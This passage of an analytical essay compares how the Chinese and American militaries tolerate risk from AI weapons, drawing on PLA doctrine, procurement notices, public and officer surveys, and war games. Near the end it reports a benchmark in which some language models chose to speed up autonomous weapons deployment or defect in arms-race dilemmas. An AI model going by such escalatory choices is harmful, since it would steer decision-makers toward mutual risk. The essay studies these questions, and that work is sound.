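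By 2024 the PLA had not released official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks its definitions are vague on purpose. Related doctrine offers the clearest clues. Probasco and colleagues describe system destruction warfare, in which the PLA tries to paralyse an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command centres. AI would help with several steps of such an attack.

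1. Satellites, ships and aircraft collect data about the enemy's forces.
2. Software combines the data and looks for weak points, such as a relay that many units depend on.
3. A decision-support system proposes which weapon should attack which target.
4. The weapon strikes before the enemy can move the target or repair the network.

Between the third and fourth steps, a person could still approve every attack. But the PLA wants AI partly to make decisions faster, which gives it a reason to shorten that approval. Some of the authors Bresnick read also want drones to have more autonomy because an enemy can jam their links and underwater vehicles can barely communicate with their operators.

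According to Kania, the PLA prefers centralised control and hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom, so she thought it unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons. But she thought it might be comfortable with a person supervising a weapon instead of directing each action.

Distrust of subordinates could, however, weaken human checks on decision-support software. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees such software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Senior commanders could use it to direct more of the battle themselves, and junior officers who know their superiors doubt their judgment might find it hard to reject its advice. The PLA could therefore keep a person in charge of every weapon and still lose much of the benefit of human checking. This is my inference from the doctrine, and confirming it would take evidence from exercises.

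### What Chinese military writers fear

Many Chinese specialists doubt that military AI is ready, and their most specific complaints are about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still records some data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has also not fought a war in more than four decades, so its engineers have little combat data for training AI. They can use data from exercises, but several authors warn that exercises are smaller and less intense than battles, and that a system trained on them may behave differently in war.

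Even a war would not necessarily solve the data shortage. Some authors point out that confusion and enemy deception make battlefield data hard to label correctly. If a drone records a burning vehicle, for example, someone must establish whether it was a tank, a decoy or a civilian truck before using the image to train a model. Chinese researchers suggest making up for the shortage with simulations, methods that learn from small samples and partnerships with commercial data companies. These may help, though a simulation can only include the enemy tricks its designers have thought of.

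The authors also worry that nobody can explain how machine learning reaches its conclusions. Some argue that this makes AI dangerous in nuclear command or early-warning systems. Others write that current systems cannot distinguish combatants from non-combatants, or that an enemy could fool them with inputs designed to cause errors. Several fear that people could lose control of a system, causing a conflict to escalate. At least one author explicitly urges caution about military AI, but most still want China to develop it because they think it offers the PLA its best chance of defeating a stronger opponent.

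CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* also reports that many Chinese defence experts fear rapid and uncontrollable escalation, but it draws on Bresnick's study, so it is not independent evidence. Separate research has found doubts about chatbots in PLA media. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China’s PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, the PLA seems to share the American view that militaries may not be able to rely on generative AI in high-stakes situations for some time.

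The complaints most relevant to safeguards are about testing. Chinese authors wrote that the PLA lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons, that tests were expensive and could be unsafe, and that engineers could not try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Some said developers were building uncrewed boats and submarines without robust standards. They called for common test data, dedicated test sites and trials of whole systems as well as parts, since a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

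American testers face some of the same difficulties, so the complaints do not prove that the PLA is unusually careless. They also describe a testing system that was still taking shape. Bresnick notes that tests for military AI had only recently become a focus, and that the authors wrote more about how to set up good testing than about what was wrong with existing tests. The articles are therefore evidence that some safeguards were missing in the early 2020s, but not that the PLA once had them and gave them up.

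### What the PLA has tried to buy

Despite the fears expressed in the journals, the PLA asked suppliers in 2023 and 2024 for software to combine data from different sensors, pick out camouflaged people, recognise submarines by their sound and help missiles distinguish targets from their surroundings. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for tools to find, identify and track targets. A person could still decide whether to attack, but a wrong identification would mislead that person.

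Other requests involve more automation. One is for a system that can control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. No operator could steer 80 drones individually, so software would have to handle most of the flying, and perhaps some of the tactics. The PLA also wants tools that predict political events from news and social media. Although these tools are not weapons, a false prediction that an enemy was about to attack could be more dangerous than a faulty drone. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on decision-support systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

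Many of the notices set deadlines of only three to six months. Like Hegseth's demand for new AI models within 30 days, these deadlines could suggest haste, but they would be evidence of weaker safeguards only if units began to use the products without further checks. The budgets are mostly small, and Probasco and colleagues think that many of the projects are prototypes or trials. A supplier may be under pressure to deliver a prototype in three months, but the PLA could then spend years testing it.

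Many requests also require suppliers to have been in business for at least three years. This crude safeguard excludes some inexperienced companies, but the PLA does not apply it everywhere. Some notices ask for language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded only in 2023.

The PLA increasingly seeks AI from outside its traditional arms makers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how the PLA mobilises civilian AI, and CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* mentions universities and private companies. The effect on safety is uncertain. A commercial laboratory may write better software than a state arms company but know less about jamming, and any chatbot it makes was probably not designed for combat.

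### Shown, tested or in service?

In September 2025 China alarmed Pentagon officials by parading several models of drone that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, reported in April 2026 that these drones could go "into battle" with crewed aircraft, but did not say whether any had entered service. Flying autonomously is also different from attacking autonomously, since a drone may keep formation with a jet by itself while the jet's pilot chooses every target.

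Two unnamed US officials made stronger claims to Frenkel and colleagues: that China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own, and that China was developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. The officials may be right, and the request for software to control 80 aircraft makes the second claim more plausible. But "battlefield decisions" could mean anything from choosing a route to choosing whom to kill, and the experiments could have involved computer simulations or live weapons. The officials also grouped China with Russia in the first claim, which makes it even harder to tell what China has done.

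CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* describes China as exploring AI for missile guidance and target detection, which is well short of fielding it. The table gives the most advanced stage these reports support for each type of system.

| System | Basis for the assessment | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that accompany fighter jets | Parade in September 2025 | Shown |
| Swarms that attack without human input | Claim by US officials | In development |
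| AI that makes battlefield decisions alone | Claim by US officials | Under test, if the claim is right |
| Decision-support and targeting software | PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 | Requested, with some trials likely |
| DeepSeek's language models | PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 | Requested |
| AI for missile guidance | CEPA's account | Under exploration |

China may already have some of these systems in service, since the PLA has no obligation to announce them. But counting every parade model and procurement notice as a fielded weapon overstates how much risk China has accepted so far.

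Even if both claims by the US officials are true, they do not show that China has broken its declared rules. A swarm that a commander can recall lacks one of the five traits, so the 2022 proposal would allow it. The swarm would also count as acceptable if it stayed under human control and obeyed the law of war. China has not explained how much control a commander must have over dozens of drones that coordinate their own attack.

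### Is there a baseline?

China's declared rules changed little between 2018 and 2025, apart from the missing references to suspension and premature use. But the definition was so narrow from the start that the PLA could have automated a great deal without any change to the text.

Outsiders cannot make such a comparison for China's practice. Neither China's papers to the UN nor the passage on military AI in its 2025 white paper names a directive on how the PLA must test an autonomous weapon. The PLA may have secret internal rules, which it could have tightened or relaxed without outsiders noticing. Without a public audit, outsiders also cannot check whether officers follow whatever rules they have.

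The complaints from 2020 to 2022 are the closest thing to a baseline, and they suggest that safeguards for military AI were weak or incomplete then. If the PLA has since written the standards its engineers asked for, its safeguards have improved even though it is buying more AI. If it has fielded new systems without waiting for those standards, it is taking more risk, but there may have been few safeguards to relax. Neither case would mean that China's safeguards have fallen. The evidence cannot rule out a third possibility, that the PLA had effective internal checks and has cut them.

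Researchers could learn more by comparing procurement notices from different years. The notices that Probasco and colleagues collected are no longer online, but the dataset could be a starting point. If notices from 2023 often required independent tests or set a maximum error rate, and similar notices from 2026 seldom did, that would be evidence that safeguards had weakened, at least for small unclassified projects.

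## Do the two militaries tolerate different levels of risk?

The PLA could be taking greater risks than American forces simply because it has always accepted more danger, even if it has never relaxed a safeguard. It could also be the more careful of the two. A lasting difference in either direction would explain some of what the two militaries do today, independent of their rivalry. Some may conclude from the Pentagon's recent orders and wars that the United States now takes more risks. Each view has some support, but the public evidence does not show which military tolerates more risk.

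### The argument from China's safety culture

An organisation's safety culture is the set of habits that determine whether its people report faults, stop dangerous work and learn from accidents. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, the American analyst Bill Drexel considers how diplomacy, industry forums and each country's safety culture influence catastrophic risks from AI. He thinks China's "deficient safety culture" is probably the greatest danger of the three, despite the Chinese government's regulations.

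Drexel and Hannah Kelley had made a historical case for this worry in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). The worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened at a Soviet power station, Chernobyl, in 1986, while the world was worrying about the arms race. A flawed reactor design and a series of operators' mistakes released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb, and the authoritarian government then mishandled the crisis. Drexel and Kelley write that Beijing's "desire to hasten progress" has invited disaster before.

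China has had disasters that fit this description. The Banqiao dam collapse in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people, and the government kept the death toll secret for decades. In 2011, while China was rapidly expanding its high-speed railways, two trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The official inquiry blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management.

Applied to weapons, the argument would go like this:

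1. Leaders demand a new system by a certain date.
2. Engineers find a fault but keep quiet, because bad news could end their careers.
3. Leaders approve the system in the belief that it works.
4. When it fails, officials hide the accident, and other units go on using it.

A military whose officials hide faults from its leaders would be dangerous, but it would not necessarily have a high tolerance for risk. Leaders who don't know about a fault have not decided to accept it, and might delay the system if they knew. Drexel argues both that Chinese leaders are willing to take risks and that their officials hide the risks from them, but only the first claim is about risk tolerance.

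### Do civilian accidents predict military ones?

There are reasons to expect a country's civilian safety habits to carry over to its military. The Soviet Union had both the Chernobyl disaster and an accident-prone submarine force. The PLA buys more and more of its AI from universities and private companies, which could bring their habits with them. It also has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has had few chances to discover which of its systems don't work.

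But a good civilian record does not guarantee a good military one. American airlines were very safe in the 1990s, while the V-22 programme was skipping planned tests. Safety cultures also change. After the Wenzhou crash, China slowed its trains and punished dozens of officials, and its high-speed network has had few fatal accidents since.

A list of disasters is a poor way to compare countries. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so at the same rate per person it would have about four times as many accidents. A fair comparison would need the rate for a particular activity, such as deaths per billion passenger-kilometres.

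Accidents inside the PLA would be better evidence, but few are public. In 2003 China announced that all 70 people aboard one of its submarines had died, and it later dismissed the navy's commander. Outsiders do not know how many smaller accidents went unannounced, so they cannot compare China's accident rate with the American one. PLA-affiliated authors have, however, complained in print that AI weapons lack testing standards, as the previous section described. The civilian record is a good reason to look for hidden faults in Chinese military AI, but we cannot infer from it how many there are.

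### Does party control make the PLA cautious?

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and party committees make the major decisions. This could mean that the PLA will be slow to hand decisions to machines. A party that fears an army acting without orders should also fear a weapon that does so, especially if nobody can explain why it chose its target. An accidental clash near Taiwan could start a war that the party had not chosen and might not survive. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, partly because it preferred centralised control.

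Distrust of officers can also make automation attractive, because a drone cannot defect, refuse an order or join a coup. In June 2024 the Chinese Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption. A leader who distrusts his officers may prefer sensor data to their reports, but he still depends on them to tell him whether the software passed its tests.

The two arguments are compatible because some kinds of AI strengthen headquarters and others weaken it. The table shows what a leadership that distrusts its officers would probably want, not what the PLA has done.

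| System | Effect on control from the top | Likely attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software that shows headquarters every unit and drafts orders | Strengthens it | Adopt quickly |
| Drones that headquarters can recall | Largely preserves it | Adopt |
| Drones that keep attacking after jamming cuts their link | Weakens it | Hesitate |
| Software that helps junior officers pick targets on their own | Weakens it | Restrict |

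A drone that loses contact with its operator is the most informative case. The PLA would likely program it to return or stop if party control matters most, and to continue its mission if winning the battle matters more. Some Chinese military writers want more autonomy because an enemy can jam the communications link. It is not publicly known which setting the PLA has chosen for most of its drones.

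Even if party control makes the PLA reluctant to use drones that act alone, it could increase other dangers. Suppose software at headquarters mistakes a ferry for a warship, and headquarters orders a nearby captain to fire. The captain can see that it is a ferry, but he has little authority to object and good reason to think objecting will be held against him. The error is more likely to kill people than in a navy that lets its captains refuse.

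Party control is therefore a better predictor of what the PLA will automate than of how much risk it will accept. American commanders also want to keep control of their weapons, though they have less reason to worry about a coup.

### Is the United States now the bigger risk-taker?

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is the clearest statement by either government that its military should accept more risk from AI. The United States has also relied on AI in a large war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the American command in the Middle East reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven, against Iran. The system got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. When the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven earlier, 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in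 the 2003 Iraq war.

China has no comparable record, but it also hasn't fought a comparable war. If two armies were equally willing to use a targeting aid in combat and only one went to war, only that one would appear to have taken the risk. War also changes which risks a military will accept, because delay may get people killed that day. The wartime Pentagon and the peacetime PLA could therefore behave very differently even if they would accept the same risks in the same circumstances.

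Having the opportunity to use AI in war does not fully excuse the United States. Starting a war means choosing to accept danger, and the United States did not have to use AI to find targets at this pace once the war began. But Maven was about nine years old by then, and using a system that soldiers have worked with for years is less reckless than rushing out a new one, even if the scale of its use in the Iran war was new.

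Differences in openness also distort the comparison, because a Chinese order like Hegseth's would probably be secret. Comparing the United States with its own past avoids much of this problem. The Pentagon was also fairly open in 2020, when it adopted its ethical principles for AI, and nobody then told staff that delay was worse than imperfect alignment. Greater openness therefore cannot explain the change, and the leadership has become more willing to accept risk, or at least to tell its staff to accept it.

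It is unclear whether the US military's risk tolerance has risen, because Hegseth's memo justified haste by describing a race. If he meant it, some of the extra risk is a response to competitors and might disappear if they slowed down. If he mainly used the race to argue for changes he wanted anyway, the memo is evidence of a high risk tolerance.

### Surveys of the public in both countries

Researchers can ask people in different countries the same questions, whatever wars those countries are fighting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China and the United States, to measure automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

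1. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's and practised five times.
2. In each of 10 rounds, they had seven or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them an answer, which could be wrong. Participants were told either that this adviser had been through extensive testing and training or that both were still under way.
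4. They could then keep their own answer or change it.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer when the advice came from AI, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI.

The experiment does not show whether Chinese participants trusted the AI more than Americans did. Horowitz and Kahn pooled the nine countries, adjusted for differences between them, and did not report a separate result for China. The Chinese participants were also all urban adults, who may differ from other Chinese people and certainly differ from PLA officers.

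Another survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), covered 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. It found the public "conditionally permissive" overall. People did not reject military AI as a whole and were uneasy mainly about fully autonomous lethal force. This finding describes all nine countries together, so it does not rank China and the United States either.

The Chinese public seems optimistic about AI in general. In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, 80 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and about 7 percent thought the harms could be greater. But about 91 percent supported mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large AI models used in social services. Neither question was about weapons, and optimism is a poor measure of risk tolerance because people who expect a technology to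 do good may still want strict safeguards.

### Surveys of American officers

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer.

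Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. Both figures include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

This result is encouraging for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard, but the test may make the cadets look better than they would in practice. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, while an officer using real targeting software may see its proposal first and have no answer of his own to defend. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of military training, since the public sample came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier.

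A military whose officers distrust AI is not necessarily safer. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the trials, about as often as the public did (45.1 percent). Distrust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and that the crew overrode it.

The cadets did pay attention to testing. Across all rounds, they changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, and 4.6 percent when told that this was unfinished. The matched public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. But the cadets had no way to check what they were told. If commanders tell careful officers that a rushed system has been thoroughly tested, those officers will rely on it more.

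In an experiment from October 2023, senior US officers trusted an AI system less if it was fully autonomous. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of a new AI system, which differed in features such as precision, human control and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with people. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians. Regulation increased trust, but whether China or Russia also had the system had no clear effect.

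One officer wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Another would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. That is a fairly high tolerance for harm to civilians, which an average trust score would not show.

The sample was small. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 high-quality responses and cautions that the officers do not represent the American military. These studies suggest that some American officers are more cautious than Hegseth's strategy, but none surveyed Chinese officers or officials, so they can't show whether Chinese officers are even more cautious.

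### Why attitudes, rules and conduct diverge

Officers can use a system without trusting it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that they may approve technologies they distrust, and calls this a serious problem. Civilians may be similar, as Kreps, George and Lushenko (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, propose that Americans are more willing to use AI than to trust it. Soldiers have another reason to use systems they distrust, because their superiors may order them to.

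A military's rules can be stricter or looser than its conduct. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that the Pentagon might never choose to field. China's proposed ban covers almost nothing, but the PLA could still forbid its officers to use many weapons the ban would permit. But a strict rule achieves little if nobody has the staff or authority to enforce it.

The people who express attitudes toward risk are often not the ones who make the decisions. American officers studying at war colleges distrust full autonomy, while their defense secretary wants faster adoption. Chinese engineers write about unreliable AI, while the PLA asks companies for more AI. Comparing the American defense secretary with Chinese engineers would make the United States look reckless, and comparing American officers with Chinese procurement notices would make China look reckless.

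### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would have to compare how the two militaries use the same kind of system against the same kind of threat. An American ship under missile attack has a better reason to switch on automatic defences than a Chinese ship on a quiet patrol. Researchers would also need rates, such as mistaken identifications per 1,000 uses, because the military that uses a system more often will usually have more accidents with it.

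Researchers would then need to know what leaders knew about a weapon's risks. If a general approved a drone knowing that it had picked the wrong target once in 100 test flights, that is evidence of his risk tolerance, but if his staff hid the result from him, it is evidence of a bad safety culture. Records should also separate danger to a military's own troops from danger to civilians, since a general may accept more risk to one group than to the other.

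The effect of rivalry is harder to remove, but some missions nearly remove it, such as the patrols both navies have run against pirates in the Gulf of Aden. If one navy routinely gave its ships' defences more freedom to fire at the same kinds of small boats there, competition with the other navy would be an unlikely explanation.

The aircraft experiment would be easier to repeat, because it uses no secret technology and a Chinese military academy could run it in an afternoon. The results would show how well future PLA officers check a machine's advice, but not how much unreliability the PLA's leaders would accept in the machines they give those officers.

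## Do people accept riskier weapons when a rival has them?

The aircraft-recognition test measures how much a cadet trusts a machine, but not whether he would accept a worse machine if China had one too. To find that out, researchers have to vary the rival's behavior and keep everything else the same. In a survey, they can tell some participants about a rival's weapons and tell others nothing about them. War games, in which people play the governments, are a less controlled way to study the same question. Americans in the surveys become more willing to build autonomous weapons when they hear that other countries are building them. Hardly any of the studies tested whether they would also accept weapons that had undergone less testing.

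### Horowitz's experiment of 2016

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans about fully autonomous weapons. Most opposed them, including most military personnel, and those who weren't sure leaned towards caution, according to Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016).

Horowitz suspected that these answers depended on context. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he asked one group a version of Carpenter's question and gave other groups some information before asking them. For example, he told some people that the weapons would protect American troops, and others that foreign countries were developing them. The groups differed only in what they read, so that probably explained any large difference in their answers.

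People who heard about foreign programmes were more supportive of autonomous weapons. Horowitz overstated this effect in a later lecture when he said that people's moral qualms "go away" once they learn that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology (The Colgate Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Later surveys found that many Americans stayed opposed.

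Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only hypothetical situations that favoured the weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had told some participants the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. But he conceded that he had told nobody they were worse, and strongly suspected that doing so would have increased opposition. This omission was minor for their dispute about public opinion, but the main question for a race to the bottom is whether people accept a worse weapon because a rival has one.

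Horowitz also used a convenience sample, which doesn't represent the American public. This is less of a concern because the group that read no extra information opposed autonomous weapons on balance, as Carpenter's respondents had. He adds that most people know little about these weapons and may have no settled opinion, so the experiment may have measured how easily an official could persuade them.

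### Later surveys of Americans

Two later polls found shifts of similar size. Brookings surveyed American internet users in August 2018 about developing AI for warfare. Gallup asked about AI-enabled autonomous weapons in spring 2025 (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

| | Brookings, 2018 | Gallup, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 2,000 | 3,128 |
| Support, no rival mentioned | 30% | 39% |
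| Oppose, no rival mentioned | 39% | 48% |
| Support if others are developing them | 45% | 53% |
| Oppose if others are developing them | 25% | 32% |

Support rose by 15 points in the first poll and 14 in the second. The share of people with no opinion hardly changed in either, so opposition fell by about as much as support rose. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support in the Gallup poll rose from 12 to 25 percent. The headline names China, but Vigers and Lall describe a question about "other nations", so the poll does not show whether China worries Americans more than another country would.

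Both polls have weaknesses. The Brookings sample was older and more male than the public, according to C4ISRNET's *How Americans feel about the robots of war* (2018). Vigers and Lall do not describe the Gallup questions as a randomised experiment. If the same people answered both questions, some may have reconsidered simply because the second mentioned a reason to.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, the closest follow-up to Horowitz's study, included an experiment within a survey of 2,500 people in the United States. Participants became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers conclude that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that many people consider taboo.

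The result for allies complicates that conclusion. Americans don't need an autonomous weapon to defend themselves against Britain, so they may have inferred from an ally's programme that the weapons work, or that respectable countries consider them acceptable. If so, some of the support that seems to come from fear of a rival is imitation, and American support might rise even if China built no autonomous weapons.

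The same study found that competition from other countries made people more willing to build the weapons but did not affect their support for global cooperation to limit military AI. This fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and is some evidence that people, at least in the American public, can feel competitive pressure and still want mutual restraint.

### Wanting a weapon and accepting a worse one

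People can support developing a weapon without wanting to use it. In a 2026 American survey reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, the most popular choice, at 49 percent, was to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. Only 21 percent wanted to develop and deploy them, with support at 35 percent among Republicans and 16 percent among Democrats. Some people who come to support work on AI weapons because a rival is developing them may therefore want their own country only to do research.

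Americans also care whether the weapons are safe. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another survey experiment, compared three worries about lethal autonomous weapons: that they are prone to accidents, that nobody would clearly be responsible for the harm, and that killing by machine is undignified. The risk of accidents had the strongest link to people's attitudes. The experiment did not test whether a rival's conduct makes people worry less about accidents.

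Researchers could test this by having some participants, but not others, read that a rival has the weapon. Within each group, half would consider a fully tested weapon and half one whose tests the military had cut short. The table shows invented levels of support.

| | Fully tested | Tests cut short |
|---|---|---|
| No rival mentioned | 50% | 30% |
| Rival has it, first possible result | 65% | 45% |
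| Rival has it, second possible result | 65% | 60% |

In the first possible result, the rival raises support for both weapons by 15 points, but cutting the tests still lowers support by 20 points. People want the weapon more but care about testing as much as before. They would accept an untested weapon more readily if it were the only one available, but a government with time to finish the tests would have just as much reason to do so. In the second result, cutting the tests lowers support by only five points, so the rival has made people care less about safety. Horowitz's experiment and the polls that followed could not distinguish these results because respondents judged only one kind of weapon.

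Lushenko came closest to testing this on professionals. He found that the existence of a Chinese or Russian version of an AI system had no clear effect on how much senior American officers trusted the system. Perhaps officers are harder to sway than the public. But he asked about trust, and an officer may want a weapon because the enemy has one, even without trusting it more.

*Beyond Killer Robots*, a January 2026 survey of nine countries, found that people who see AI as risky were more supportive of its military uses, although the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see the risks as a reason their own side needs the technology. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. These are correlations from a single survey, and one belief may not cause the other. People who follow news of the war in Ukraine,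 for example, may have learned from it both to fear AI and to think that armies need it.

### War games with autonomous forces and AI weapons

Players in a war game, unlike survey participants, have to deal with the other side's response. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an exploratory game about a future crisis in Asia in which militaries used AI and autonomous forces widely. Players chose how much autonomy to give their machines, and some changed the setting to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation.

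The players used autonomy as a threat, much as a government might put its forces on alert, and such a threat works partly because it gives up some control. Facing a rival therefore affected how much human control they kept over machines they already had, which is a different source of danger from skipping tests. But the players were not spending their country's money or risking anyone's life, and one exploratory game cannot show how often such a crisis would escalate.

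In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues published a larger study, *Human vs. Machine*, in which 214 national-security experts worked in teams to advise the American side in a fictional crisis with China. The researchers varied the accuracy of an AI weapon, its crew's training and China's response, then gave the same crisis to language models. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they changed significantly when the scenario changed.

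The first two conditions are close to the safeguards at issue here, since an army can raise accuracy by testing and reduce mistakes by training. The game tests how people handle an imperfect weapon during a crisis with a rival. However, the researchers did not vary whether China had a similar weapon, so the game cannot show whether a rival's AI makes people accept a more flawed weapon.

### *Intelligence Rising*

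*Intelligence Rising* is the largest set of games about an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players mostly compete over a future AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine, but autonomous weapons also come up.

1. Four teams usually play the American government, the Chinese government and a large technology company from each country.
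2. In each turn, every team chooses two policies and divides its research effort between projects, including safety research. It does not know what the others have chosen.
3. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice.
4. A team that reaches the most advanced AI may deploy it or wait. If it deploys, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait. No team delayed because of immediate safety concerns, even though many players knew a lot about AI risk and had argued for safety earlier in the game. Companies often neglected safety research until the end, then rushed to catch up. Some games went better because players agreed to pause before anyone was close to winning.

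This looks like the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, partly because of the game's rules. The most advanced AI brings an enormous advantage, and the games lasted less than five hours on average, so a team that waits near the end may never get another turn. Players also lose nothing real if they roll badly. No comparison games had a team develop the technology without a competitor. Some teams might have deployed it even without a rival, out of curiosity or to see how the story ended.

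Countries usually competed over autonomous weapons through the companies. American government teams asked them to help build the weapons, and in quite a few games the companies agreed in return for resources or favourable policies. Other companies refused. Sometimes a company did the work in secret. Players rarely made agreements between countries to slow down, and somebody usually broke them. The facilitators made cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort the players had put into checking compliance.

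The players portrayed China as at least as diligent as the United States about AI safety, and usually as more predictable. In the games, the companies were the least responsible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, as long as an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy.

But few of the players probably had first-hand knowledge of Chinese decision-making. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere but none in China, and eight entirely online. Most participants came from groups interested in AI strategy and risk, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many players, who were mainly American and European, were less comfortable playing China,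 and that it isn't clear whether those who felt confident portrayed it accurately.

The result therefore reflects what these mostly Western players imagined a Chinese government would do. Still, it is nearly the opposite of the argument from China's safety culture. The players spend time thinking about AI risk, and they did not automatically assume that China would be the reckless side. They may have expected a centralised government to control its companies more easily, and in the games the Chinese government and its company often acted as one team.

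The evidence from the games also depends on the three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided the results of many actions and co-wrote the paper about it. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so some of the patterns they describe rest partly on memory.

### Language models in arms-race games

Language models can play thousands of games, but their choices don't show how governments behave. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison is also old now, as it used models from 2024 or earlier. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes dilemmas, most of them structured as standard two-player games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

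Each model played against a copy of itself. Overall, the models reached the outcome with the highest combined score 61 percent of the time, but this fell to 47 percent in prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent in stag hunts.

Individual models' scores varied widely around these averages. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 percent, although both are American models that faced the same choices. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 8 percent, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 9 percent. The scores of DeepSeek and Grok are not evidence of how the Chinese and American governments would act.

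Wording also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed the models only the scores in a prisoner's dilemma, the models made the selfish choice about 91 percent of the time. A trusted mediator who recommended moves to both players raised the overall rate of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in games of chicken, models that expected the other side to give way often pressed on, and binding contracts raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6 to 38 percent.

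In militaries that use language models as planning aids, an officer who asks whether to match a rival's deployment may get different advice depending on which company made the model and how he phrased the question.

### Would Chinese decision-makers react in the same way?

Only one of these experiments randomly varied what Chinese participants read. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in China, the United States, Brazil and Germany. They varied the stated risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the risk. Chinese participants were more supportive of the weapons overall, and the type of enemy made no significant difference.

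The similar response to risk is evidence against the idea that the Chinese public doesn't care about accidents. The result for the type of enemy is harder to apply, because participants were not told that the aggressive state had autonomous weapons. One might still have expected the state to increase support, since it is a more capable opponent than a terrorist group. The result leaves open whether news of an American programme would change Chinese opinion, and whether it would do so as much as news of foreign programmes changes American opinion.

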